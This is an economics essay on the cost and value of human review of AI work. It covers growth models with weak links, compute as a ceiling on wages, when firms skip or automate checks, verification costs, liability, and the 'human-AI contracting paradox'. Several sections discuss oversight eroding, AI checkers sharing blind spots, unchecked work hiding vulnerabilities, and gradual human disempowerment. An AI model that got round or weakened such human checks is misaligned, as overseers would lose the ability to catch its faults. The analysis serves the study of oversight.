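Software is about 2% of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger case from Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2. The same automation would double GDP if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ is 0.75.

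Under the formula, the inputs that AI doesn't replace go from receiving half of all income to receiving all of an income that is 19% larger. They therefore earn about 2.4 times as much, provided that displaced workers don't crowd into the same tasks. But human review is itself cognitive work. If AI replaces all cognitive labour, reviewers are displaced too, and the weak links that gain are physical work, land and equipment.

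### Two simulations of future growth

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research too, so better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines. They run one simulation in which machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

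In the March version, if AI continues past patterns, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In slides from a May 2026 talk, Jones raises these figures to 2.6% and 15%.

In the faster simulation, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the updated figures, compared with just under 10% in the March version. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy will have infinite income, but the result shows that weak links in this model delay the acceleration without preventing it.

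The future of human work depends on whether machines eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti model a case in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the very long run, labour receives all income, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do every task, capital eventually receives all income. Yet in the slower simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. We may therefore learn very little from growth figures in the coming decades about whether human judgment will keep its value.

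Critics of this work mostly accept that weak links slow growth but disagree about how long people will remain the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses an earlier version of the paper. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects firms to direct research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be most profitable. He also suggests adding AI workers as a separate kind of labour that can grow much faster than the human population, and allowing AI to speed up AI research in particular. Coey concedes that proposing these changes is much easier than modelling them.

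*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) formalises something close to the first suggestion. In its model, machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks for which they have little data. Automation keeps spreading, which outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income grows. When a human step becomes expensive, it attracts investment that may later automate it. For code review, the relevant data would be past reviews, which firms routinely collect.

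Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) takes a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model, with σ at 0.2, and disputes how soon automation will spread. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines can do all the tasks that matter for growth, human labour no longer limits growth even with a low σ, although energy and other physical limits might. The argument that the past is a poor guide is somewhat persuasive, because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. But it relies on a forecast that progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

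Conversable Economist endorses Jones's case for slow growth and adds that organisations and political systems may also take a long time to adapt. If so, people would remain bottlenecks for reasons other than AI's capabilities. A company might keep its approval step for years because nobody has agreed on how to operate without it, and the reviewer's shadow price would stay high.

### The cost of compute as a ceiling on wages

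However scarce human review becomes, no firm will pay more for it than an equally good replacement would cost. This is the central result of Restrepo's model of the very long run in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (computing resources), and that the total supply of compute will keep growing.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, the economy can't keep growing or the work's value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He lists energy production and decision making among the possible bottlenecks, and hospitality and judicial work among the possible examples of supplementary work.

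In the model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did one bottleneck task, its value relative to compute would keep rising, because compute grows while the number of people stays the same. It would eventually be worth using compute for the task, however much it took. From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute the worker saves. If an AI review of the same quality costs $30, including the cost of verifying that quality, a human reviewer can't earn more than $30 for an hour-long review, even if it allows the release of a change worth $1,000.

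The weak-link function shows how the ceiling works. Again let σ be 0.5 and human work be one unit, but now suppose that 100 units of AI work can replace one unit of human work. The firm can then divide its AI capacity between the AI step and the human step.

| Total AI capacity | Shadow price if only people can do the human step | Human share | Shadow price if AI can do it too | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
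| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 91% | 0.83 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.83 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 0.83 | 9% |

Replacing a person in the human step takes 100 units of AI. At a capacity of 10, a unit of human work is worth 100 times as much as a unit of AI work, so beyond that the firm gains by putting some of its AI into the human step. The price of human work then stays at 0.83, and its share of the value falls as output grows. If AI improves at the human step so that 4 units can replace a person, the maximum price of human work drops to 0.44.

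Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, analyses the same contrast using a task with two complementary parts. When machines can do only one part, wages rise towards a fixed ceiling, labour's share approaches 100%, and growth eventually stops unless people become more productive or more numerous. When machines can do both parts, growth continues and labour's share approaches zero. Wages then stop rising if machines are perfect substitutes for people, and rise more slowly than output if they are close but imperfect substitutes. Growiec also finds that employment rises with partial automation and falls with full automation, because people choose to work less when wages are low relative to total income.

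Both of Growiec's cases go through a period when machines do one part and people do the other. During that period, human work becomes more valuable and takes a growing share, as in the first two rows of the table. A firm that sees review costs rising can't tell from this alone whether review will stay human or AI review is still too expensive.

Restrepo expects average wages after full automation to be higher than before AI of this kind existed, even though labour's share of income approaches zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discuss the chapter in *Discussion*, are less confident. They point out that workers could still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the example above, the fall from 0.83 to 0.44 is such a loss for people whose work had become valuable because AI could do everything else.

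They also argue that the ceiling may not matter for a long time, because compute can cost far more than a worker. They cite an analysis that found that, for tasks computer vision systems could already do, human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. For work with text and code, the thousandfold fall in the price of language models suggests that the ceiling could come down sooner, though a low price for AI review matters only if the review is good enough.

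### Steps that may stay human

Restrepo's ceiling holds only if AI can supply an acceptable replacement at some finite cost. AI might be unable to do this for some human steps, even if its judgment becomes as good as human judgment, because the law requires a person, people want a person to decide, or somebody has to be responsible.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, includes legally required human involvement among the limits on how much work AI can take over. If a law requires a licensed engineer to approve every software release, no amount of compute can replace that approval. The most the engineer can be paid then depends on what the release is worth and on how many other licensed engineers would approve it for less.

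However, such a law may make the approval valuable without making careful judgment valuable. If the law requires only a signature that takes a minute, the software team's reviewer can approve 360 changes in a six-hour day, far more than the thirty that the agent drafts, so human approval is no longer a bottleneck. To keep human attention scarce, the law would have to require something that takes attention, such as a written reason for each decision. Legislators can also change the law, and firms have more reason to lobby for that as the requirement becomes more expensive.

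Human involvement may also be part of what people are paying for. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement make a contest worth watching. Coey makes a similar point about "authenticity", which technology by definition can't supply if people want a real person. Restrepo considers a related objection about the human touch in therapy and medicine, and replies that enough compute could make up for any shortfall. Few parents, for instance, would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

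Restrepo's reply is persuasive when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but not when they want a human to do the work, as in sport. Most of what overseers do seems closer to medicine than to sport. People who buy software rarely know whether a person read the code, and would probably accept an AI check if it caught more faults. A defendant facing prison, though, might insist on a human judge even if an AI made fewer mistakes. But that preference wouldn't necessarily keep judges' pay rising. If judicial work is supplementary, as Restrepo suggests it might be, the economy can grow without making it ever more valuable.

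Responsibility is harder to classify because it combines judgment with a promise to bear the consequences. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists liability, verification costs and quality assurance as reasons firms don't use AI for everything it can do. Suppose one in a hundred approved changes causes $5,000 of damage, and the approver must pay for it. The approver will want at least $50 per change for taking that risk, on top of payment for the time spent reading.

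A company or an insurer can also take on that risk. If an AI vendor offers to cover the same damage for $40 a change, the firm can buy the guarantee and do without the approver. The firm is more likely to keep a human approver when money can't cover the penalty, such as losing a professional licence or going to prison. Even then, it is paying partly for someone to accept blame. It has a reason to pay for good judgment as well only if the approver has the time, information and authority to stop a bad release.

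## The firm's choice: drop the human check, replace it or improve it

When human review becomes expensive, a firm can pay for more of it, skip it or hand it to another AI. The choice depends mostly on how often the AI being reviewed is wrong and how much of the resulting damage the firm has to pay for.

### When skipping the check pays

In the weak-link function with σ = 0.5, 100 units of AI work and one unit of human work produce an output of 0.99. Doubling the human work raises output to 1.96. If the firm drops the human step, it can release all 100 units.

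Some of those units will be faulty. Let p be the share of unreviewed work that is good, and suppose each faulty item costs the firm L times what a good item is worth. Assume that reviewed work is always good. With A units of AI work and one unit of human work, reviewed output is A/(A + 1), and unreviewed output is worth

A × (p − (1 − p)L)

Bypass therefore pays when

L < (p − 1/(A + 1)) / (1 − p)

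If 95% of unreviewed work is good, the limits are:

| AI work (A) | Reviewed output | Unreviewed output, before counting errors | Bypass pays if L is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 19 |

The limit never exceeds p/(1 − p), which is 19 here, however fast the AI becomes. At that level of harm, the gain from 19 good items equals the loss from one bad one. Faster AI therefore makes bypass more attractive at first, but eventually only reliability and harm matter. If the share of the AI's work that is good rises from 95% to 99%, the highest possible limit rises from 19 to 99.

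Hiring does little to change this. With 100 units of AI work, a second unit of human work lowers the limit only from 18.8 to 18.6. To bring it back down to 9, the firm would need 100 units of human work, the same amount as its AI work.

A firm can also review some work and release the rest unreviewed. The software team from the first section has 24 drafts a day that its reviewer can't get to. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and cost $5,000 each, while the rest are worth $1,000 each. An unreviewed change is then worth $700 on average, so releasing those 24 brings in $16,800 a day before the small cost of drafting them. If a fault costs $20,000, each unreviewed change loses $50 on average. The team would do best to release the changes where a fault would be cheap and queue the rest for review, provided it can tell them apart without reading them.

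These averages are a poor guide for a firm that one bad release could bankrupt. They also leave out any damage that the firm doesn't pay for.

### When the reviewer skips the check

A firm can require a human check and still not get one, because the worker decides how much effort to put into checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the output, or give it to an AI without checking. The employer judges the worker only by results.

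In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses them 6 and 12. Some workers are so bad at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Such a worker gets an average of 3.1 from delegating without checking, and the same from doing the task by hand if that takes 1.4 units of effort. If it takes slightly more, the worker hands everything to the AI. The employer then gets 4.9 per task instead of about 7.1, which includes a deduction for part of the worker's effort.

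The jump occurs because each extra task the worker delegates brings the same gain or loss, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. Better AI can make the employer worse off for the same reason. Suppose the task takes one unit of effort. When the AI's success rate is 65%, the worker does the task by hand and the employer gets 7.2. When the rate rises to 70%, the worker delegates without checking and the employer gets only 6.2.

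Workers who are good at spotting AI errors choose to check for them, and an employer with such workers can do better than it did before AI. This gives firms a reason to select or train better overseers. But Huang and colleagues find that greater skill at checking can lead some workers to delegate too much, so training doesn't always help. The firm could also reward accuracy more strongly, but the cost of doing so depends on how rare the errors are.

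### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues have a model of which tasks a firm can afford to check. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S

Here i is the difficulty of automating the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is effective computing power. The expert's wage is w, and S is the expert's experience. The time t is how long the true result takes to show, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

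A task is worth automating if the cost to automate is below the wage. It is worth checking if the cost to verify is below a budget, B, which is the most the firm will spend on checking it. This gives four zones of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

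Suppose the wage is $100, the budget is $50, and a mistake takes five hours to show. With an experience level of 20, verification costs $25, so a task that AI does cheaply is in the safe zone. If experience falls to 8, verification costs $62.50 and the task moves into the risk zone, although the AI hasn't changed.

Catalini and colleagues derive four results from their core model:

- As computing power grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%. Human experience limits the share that people can afford to verify.
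- Experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend practising, whether on real work or in simulations. Halving the practice therefore halves experience and doubles the cost to verify.
- Alignment, meaning how closely the agents' work matches what people intended, settles at T/(T + ηG). T is the time people spend steering and checking, and η is how quickly unchecked agents drift. G is the gap between the share of tasks worth automating and the share that people can afford to verify. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 raises alignment from 20% to 56%.
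- A larger budget for checking, more simulated practice and faster feedback all increase the share of tasks that people can afford to verify.

The proofs are short, and the results follow mostly from the assumptions. The model takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and it assumes that people do less routine work as AI spreads. It also assumes that firms use AI for every task it does cheaply, whether or not anyone can check the result. The core model therefore shows how much unchecked work there would be if firms bypassed review, but not that they would choose to do so.

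Some tasks are safe to automate even if nobody understands how the AI does them, because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. They contrast these with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

Hiring more experienced reviewers may not make checking cheaper. In an extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. For example, a reviewer with four times the experience might check four times as fast but earn eight times as much, so each check would cost twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease", and it would push firms towards replacing human review even though better reviewers were available.

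### Letting an AI do the checking

The cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows. In the model, the firm uses whichever check is cheaper. If an AI check costs $20 in the example above, the firm uses it instead of the $62.50 human check, and the task nominally returns to the safe zone.

The danger of using an AI checker is that its errors may be correlated with those of the AI it checks. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty that multiplies η, the rate of drift, whenever an AI does the checking. They assume that the penalty is far above 1. Since drift also depends on the gap, an AI checker that cuts the gap to a quarter of its size makes alignment worse only if the penalty is above 4. Their warning about false confidence is plausible, but it depends on the size of the penalty, which nobody has measured.

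A simpler calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose 5% of an AI's work is faulty, and an AI checker catches 90% of the faults, which the firm then repairs. Then 0.5% of the released work is faulty. By the earlier formula, the firm can release it without human review if a fault costs less than 199 times the value of a good item.

Suppose the checker shares the AI worker's blind spots for 60% of the faults and catches 90% of the rest. The faulty share is then 3.2%, and the limit drops to about 30. A firm that assumed independent errors might use this system for work where a fault costs 100 times the value of a good item. It would lose, on average, more than twice the value of a good item on each item it released.

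The AI checker is still better than no check, since the limit without a check was 19. But the firm would be wrong to trust the checker with work that is too risky for it. To avoid doing so, the firm needs people to examine a sample of what the checker has passed.

### Harm that falls on other people

A firm may also choose bypass because other people bear much of the damage. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues measure the harm from unchecked AI work as

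(1 − alignment) × (share of AI work that nobody verifies) × (amount of AI work)

They call it a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks fine when it arrives. One of their examples is a codebase that passes all its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability.

Suppose a software change is worth $1,000 if it works, while a faulty one is worth nothing and causes $40,000 of damage, of which the firm pays only $10,000. If 5% of changes are faulty, the firm gains an average of $450 from each change it releases without review. When everyone's losses are counted, each of these releases causes an average net loss of $1,050.

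Catalini and colleagues also extend their model to let firms choose how much to spend on verification. A firm that bears only part of the harm spends too little, and its spending falls towards zero as its share of the harm does. Verification also creates tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, cheap unchecked work can drive checked work out of the market. Catalini and colleagues only sketch these results and leave the full treatment to a later version, but the argument about harm to outsiders is standard economics and doesn't depend on their equations.

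### Rivals who skip review

Suppose two firms sell the same software changes, and each pays $10 for a draft. One also pays $100 for review, while the other skips review and accepts that 5% of its changes are faulty. If each fault costs the second firm less than $2,000, its costs are lower and it can undercut the first.

Even a monopolist could make this saving, but it can also afford to keep a check that doesn't pay for itself, perhaps because its managers think careful work is right. A firm with thin margins may have to drop the check to survive.

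Competition can also spread the harm a firm causes among its rivals, so the firm ignores most of it. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), models this for layoffs. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less at every firm in the industry. With N equal firms, each bears only 1/N of the lost sales.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative case, a firm that automates a task saves 70% of a wage, but the industry loses sales worth 35% of that wage. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, while each of ten equal firms bears only 3.5% and so automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for the ten together. Each firm does this whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold. They conclude that only a tax on automation would solve the problem.

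Their model doesn't include oversight, and in its basic version AI work is as good as human work. The same reasoning would apply to review if one firm's faults also damaged its rivals. For example, a law firm that sends out careless AI-drafted contracts might make clients distrust all AI-drafted contracts, including those other firms check properly.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other firms. Unlike the buyers in the layoff model, these firms bear costs from unsafe output, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider can profit from making one. Competition among the firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. If software customers can't tell whether anyone reviewed the code, they can't reward review in this way.

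Most formal work on competition and AI safety deals with companies that develop the most advanced systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar result in these models, in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when two firms face a shared disaster, their behavior depends on the level of risk. They race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, and either is possible in between. Holding back is harder when the firms can hide their progress.

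In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), rivals can avoid disaster by stopping if they can see each other's decisions and trust each other to be rational. When trust is low, disaster is certain. Everyday review seems closer to the conditions that lead to racing, because a single faulty release rarely threatens a whole industry and firms can't easily see how carefully their rivals check. But this comparison is loose, because the models don't include reviewers.

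There is a little experimental evidence on how people respond to a careless rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

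People often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change their choices. This contradicted the hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Evidence for the effect in the title is weaker because a player's position in the race was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The results fit the worry that carelessness spreads between competitors, but the participants were not running companies, and their Unsafe choices put only themselves at risk.

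### Does competition remove people altogether?

Some researchers expect competition to remove people from far more than code review. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues for "gradual disempowerment". They argue that as AI systems become more capable than human experts, organisations replace people first as workers and then as decision-makers, and that the same happens in culture and government. Human influence wears away until institutions no longer serve human interests, without any AI system having to seize power.

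Each step in this process might look to a firm like the bypass calculation. A manager drops a check that costs more than it saves, and nobody decides that people in general should stop overseeing AI.

Jedlička objects that the argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means, and organise against it. They can also resist a technology before it arrives, because they act on what they expect. Customers, unions or voters could demand human review even when it is unprofitable. Jedlička's historical comparisons show that such resistance is plausible, but they don't establish how strong it would be.

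*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to the 2025 argument, objects instead that people who own companies and other assets would still receive the income from them after AI had taken over the work. Competition gives these owners a reason to let AI run their businesses without oversight, but not to let AI own them. The notes also argue that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they should be able to coordinate, and that governments can regulate companies.

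This reply accepts much of the argument about human checks. On this view, people will do almost none of the work or decision-making, which is good if the AI reliably does what people want. The reply also accepts that power could become concentrated among a few owners. The main disagreement is whether people can keep control without checking individual decisions. The owners lose little by dropping the checks if the AI is reliable enough, but otherwise they may not discover the problem until the people who could have corrected it have left.

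### Who will train the next overseers?

Skipping or automating routine work can also reduce the supply of future overseers, because juniors develop judgment by doing that work alongside experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, the loss of experience raises the cost of verification and moves more tasks into the risk zone.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why the market may not fix this. Novices gain a lot from working with a skilled expert, but they can't borrow against their future earnings to pay for it. Instead they work for the expert in return, as apprentices do. Automation threatens this exchange by making their labour less valuable to the expert.

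Suppose a junior does $50,000 of routine work a year, earns $30,000 and takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time, so the firm breaks even. If an AI agent can do the same work for $1,000, the firm loses $49,000 a year by training the junior. The training may still be worth more than that over a career, but the junior can't afford it. The firm could pay for it, but a rival that spent nothing on training could then hire the trained overseer.

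Firms have a reason to teach skills that are useful only to them, such as familiarity with their own code. They have less reason to teach general judgment, which any employer can use.

The effects could take years to appear, because experts trained before AI continue to work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) warns that verification may seem stable while the supply of future evaluators shrinks. Each check would then become more expensive, even in fields where review works well today.

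Firms can also use experts' corrections to train the AI to replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Suppose a lawyer earns $200 for correcting a contract, and the correction lowers the future pay of 10,000 lawyers by ten cents each, or $1,000 in total. The lawyer takes the job because they personally lose only ten cents, and another lawyer would accept it if they refused.

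Human review is more attractive to the firm in the short run because it pays for both a checked contract and training data. The training data also makes it easier to stop paying for review later. Catalini and colleagues mention the Codifier's Curse only outside their core model, so the model doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

The case for a shortage of overseers is reasonable but incomplete. The core model fixes wages, so it leaves out how people would respond to higher pay. If overseers become scarce and well paid, more people will want to train, and some will find a way to pay for it, as medical students do. AI could also make training faster through realistic simulations. Catalini and colleagues recommend this, but point out that AI can learn any task people can simulate perfectly, so simulation helps least with the unfamiliar cases where human judgment matters most.

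### Making review pay

A firm has much more reason to invest in review if it has to pay for the damage its AI causes. In the example of the two competing software firms, review costs $100 per change and pays for itself once each fault costs the firm $2,000. If the firm pays only $500 of the damage from each fault, it saves money by skipping review. If a court makes it pay $5,000 per fault, review prevents an expected loss of $250 per change.

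Catalini and colleagues find the same effect in their extension. The amount a firm should spend on checking rises with its liability and with how much AI work it uses, since more AI work means more possible damage. It falls as the AI becomes better aligned. Catalini and colleagues also expect some AI companies to compete on guarantees, selling a result and promising to pay if it is wrong.

Such a guarantee can also help buyers recognise careful work. Suppose one provider reviews every change, at $100 each, and has a fault rate of 0.5%, while another reviews nothing and has a fault rate of 5%. Both promise to pay the customer a fixed amount for each fault. The careful provider pays out less often, but this saves it more than the review costs only if the payment exceeds about $2,200. If a fault costs the customer $1,000, a promise to cover just that loss isn't enough to show which provider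 is careful.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) examines whether courts would enforce larger payments. Under the English ruling *Cavendish*, that depends on whether the penalty protects a legitimate interest, which here would be keeping human oversight effective. But this interest exists only if large penalties already help buyers tell careful providers from careless ones.

Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to enforce only compensation, no provider can prove that it is careful, and courts have no reason to enforce anything more. If people expect courts to be more permissive, a market with credible guarantees may develop. Bauer also finds that losing insurance cover for long enough can destroy this better outcome, and that restoring the cover doesn't bring it back. The result concerns the logic of the legal rule and doesn't predict how judges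 will decide.

Liability also works less well when a firm can't pay for the damage it could cause. A start-up with $1 million has little reason to worry about the other $49 million of a $50 million loss. Insurance can cover the gap, but it encourages careful review only if insurers charge less to firms that review carefully, and for that they need evidence that the review works.

Regulators can create similar incentives. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from using AI, which may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but require funding.

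Better tools can make review profitable without any change in the law. If logs, tests and clear summaries let the software reviewer check a change properly in twenty minutes instead of an hour, the check costs about $33 and pays for itself when a fault would cost the firm more than about $670, a third of the earlier amount. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competing developers, finds that cheaper computing could raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

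None of these incentives specifically protects human review. Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent faults, and the firm will use an AI checker if it prevents them for less. If a $20 AI check leaves 3.2% of changes faulty and a $100 human check leaves 0.5%, the human check is the better choice when each fault costs the firm more than about $3,000. If the AI checker improves until it leaves only 1% faulty, that threshold rises to $16,000.

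## Why attentive reviewers cost more as AI errors become rare

A firm that pays $100 for a careful human check may not get one, because the firm can more easily tell whether the finished work was right than whether the reviewer read it carefully. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread has almost the same record as a careful one.

### What it costs to make checking worthwhile

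Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written items one at a time. Checking an item takes effort that the reviewer values at c, and a check finds and fixes any error. The AI gets a share ε of the items wrong, and the employer pays a bonus b for every item that turns out right.

A reviewer who checks an item earns b − c. A reviewer who approves it unread gets the bonus only if the AI was right, and so earns b × (1 − ε) on average. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

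b ≥ c/ε

If checking an item takes $1 worth of effort, the bonus must be $10 when the AI errs on 10% of items, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. A careful reviewer earns this bonus on every item, even though the work gets no harder. Economists call the excess a rent, meaning pay above the minimum a person would accept for the work.

Suppose a missed error costs the employer $10,000 and a check takes effort worth c = $1. The check prevents more expected damage than the effort it takes as long as the error rate, ε, is above 0.01%. But the employer pays a bonus of c/ε for the check, which is worthwhile only if the error rate is at least 1%. At that rate, the bonus and the expected loss are both $100.

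| AI error rate | Bonus needed per item | Expected loss per item without checks | Cheaper option for the employer | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 | Pay the bonus | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | Either | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 | Skip the check | $10 |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $1 | Skip the check | $1 |

If the employer could watch the reviewer think, it would need to pay only $1 per check in every row.

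The bonus is expensive because the reviewer can't lose money. At an error rate of 1%, a $100 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive, and a perfect reviewer would never pay it. But at 0.1% the fine would have to be $1,000, and few employees would accept those terms because even careful reviewers sometimes miss errors. Employers more often threaten dismissal, but that also requires a rent, since it only works if the job pays better than the alternatives.

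Keeping reviewers attentive also costs the firm nothing extra until errors are fairly rare. If it already has to pay them $20 an item to retain them, it can make the whole $20 depend on correct work. That is enough incentive as long as the error rate is at least 5%.

Many reviewers would check partly out of conscience. If missing an error would feel as bad as losing $50, the reviewer needs no bonus at a 10% error rate, but still needs $50 at 1% and $950 at 0.1%. Guilt over missed errors, like money, becomes a weaker incentive as errors become rarer. Pride in doing the job properly may remain a stronger incentive, since it doesn't depend on finding anything.

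### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary of their work in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, but the failures can be very expensive. Firms therefore want a person to check the output, but the pay needed to keep that person vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. A rational manager may limit or delay the use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results.

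The simple example shows all three responses. An employer whose AI errs on 10% of items pays $10 an item for reliable work. Upgrading to an AI that errs on 1% would raise the cost to $100, so the employer prefers the worse AI. If a person could do each item properly by hand for $30, the employer would avoid AI at error rates between about 0.3% and 3.3%. Below 0.3%, it would use the AI without a human check.

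In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models how more accurate AI can reduce human effort so much that the human and AI together perform worse, and tests the idea with professional recruiters.

Bastani and Cachon also find that firms do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the AI errs on 1% of items, and all those errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the items, its error rate there is 10%. The employer can then offer a $10 bonus on those items alone, which averages $1 across all items instead of $100. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a "third skill", separate from reviewing its output and fixing it.

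Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, which helps, but less than proportionally. If better tools cut the effort of a check to a quarter, the lowest error rate at which the employer can afford the bonus only halves, from 1% to 0.5%.

### Other ways to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to reviewers who can choose any level of effort and who catch more errors the harder they work. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct items, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε to keep effort above a given level. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

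Random spot checks don't solve the problem. An employer who inspects one item in ten and pays bonuses only on those items has to make each bonus ten times as large to keep the reviewer's expected pay the same. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't solve it either, because two people who approve everything without reading it always agree.

Yin and colleagues also prove that expected pay must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, under any payment rule based only on which items came out right. However, their minimum for this general case grows much more slowly than c/ε. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so it triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while c/ε rises a hundredfold.

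How much the employer must pay depends heavily on the payment rule. At an error rate of 1%, the employer could pay a bonus of $158 if the next 100 items are all correct and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who checks none of them has a 37% chance of the bonus, which is worth just under $58. A reviewer who checks them all gets $158 for $100 of effort, a slightly better net gain of $58. The employer pays $1.58 an item instead of $100.

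The run has to get longer as the AI improves, because at a 0.1% error rate the same 100 items would need a bonus of about $1,050. A reviewer who misses a single error loses the whole bonus, so they mustn't learn of a miss during the run, or they would have no reason to keep checking. Still, the paradox is much less severe than c/ε implies if the employer can wait for results and the reviewer can bear the risk.

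The employer could also pay reviewers for the checking itself, if the checking can be observed. When Huang and colleagues add a reward for observable checking to their model, more workers check and fewer let quality fall, although the benefit varies with workers' abilities. In practice, a log can record that a reviewer opened a file and spent ten minutes on it, but not whether they thought about it.

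### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to add errors on purpose. For a random share of items, the employer already knows the right answer, shows the reviewer a wrong AI output, and pays a bonus for correcting it. Data-labelling companies have long used test items with known answers, but when the AI gets those items right, they give the reviewer little reason to check.

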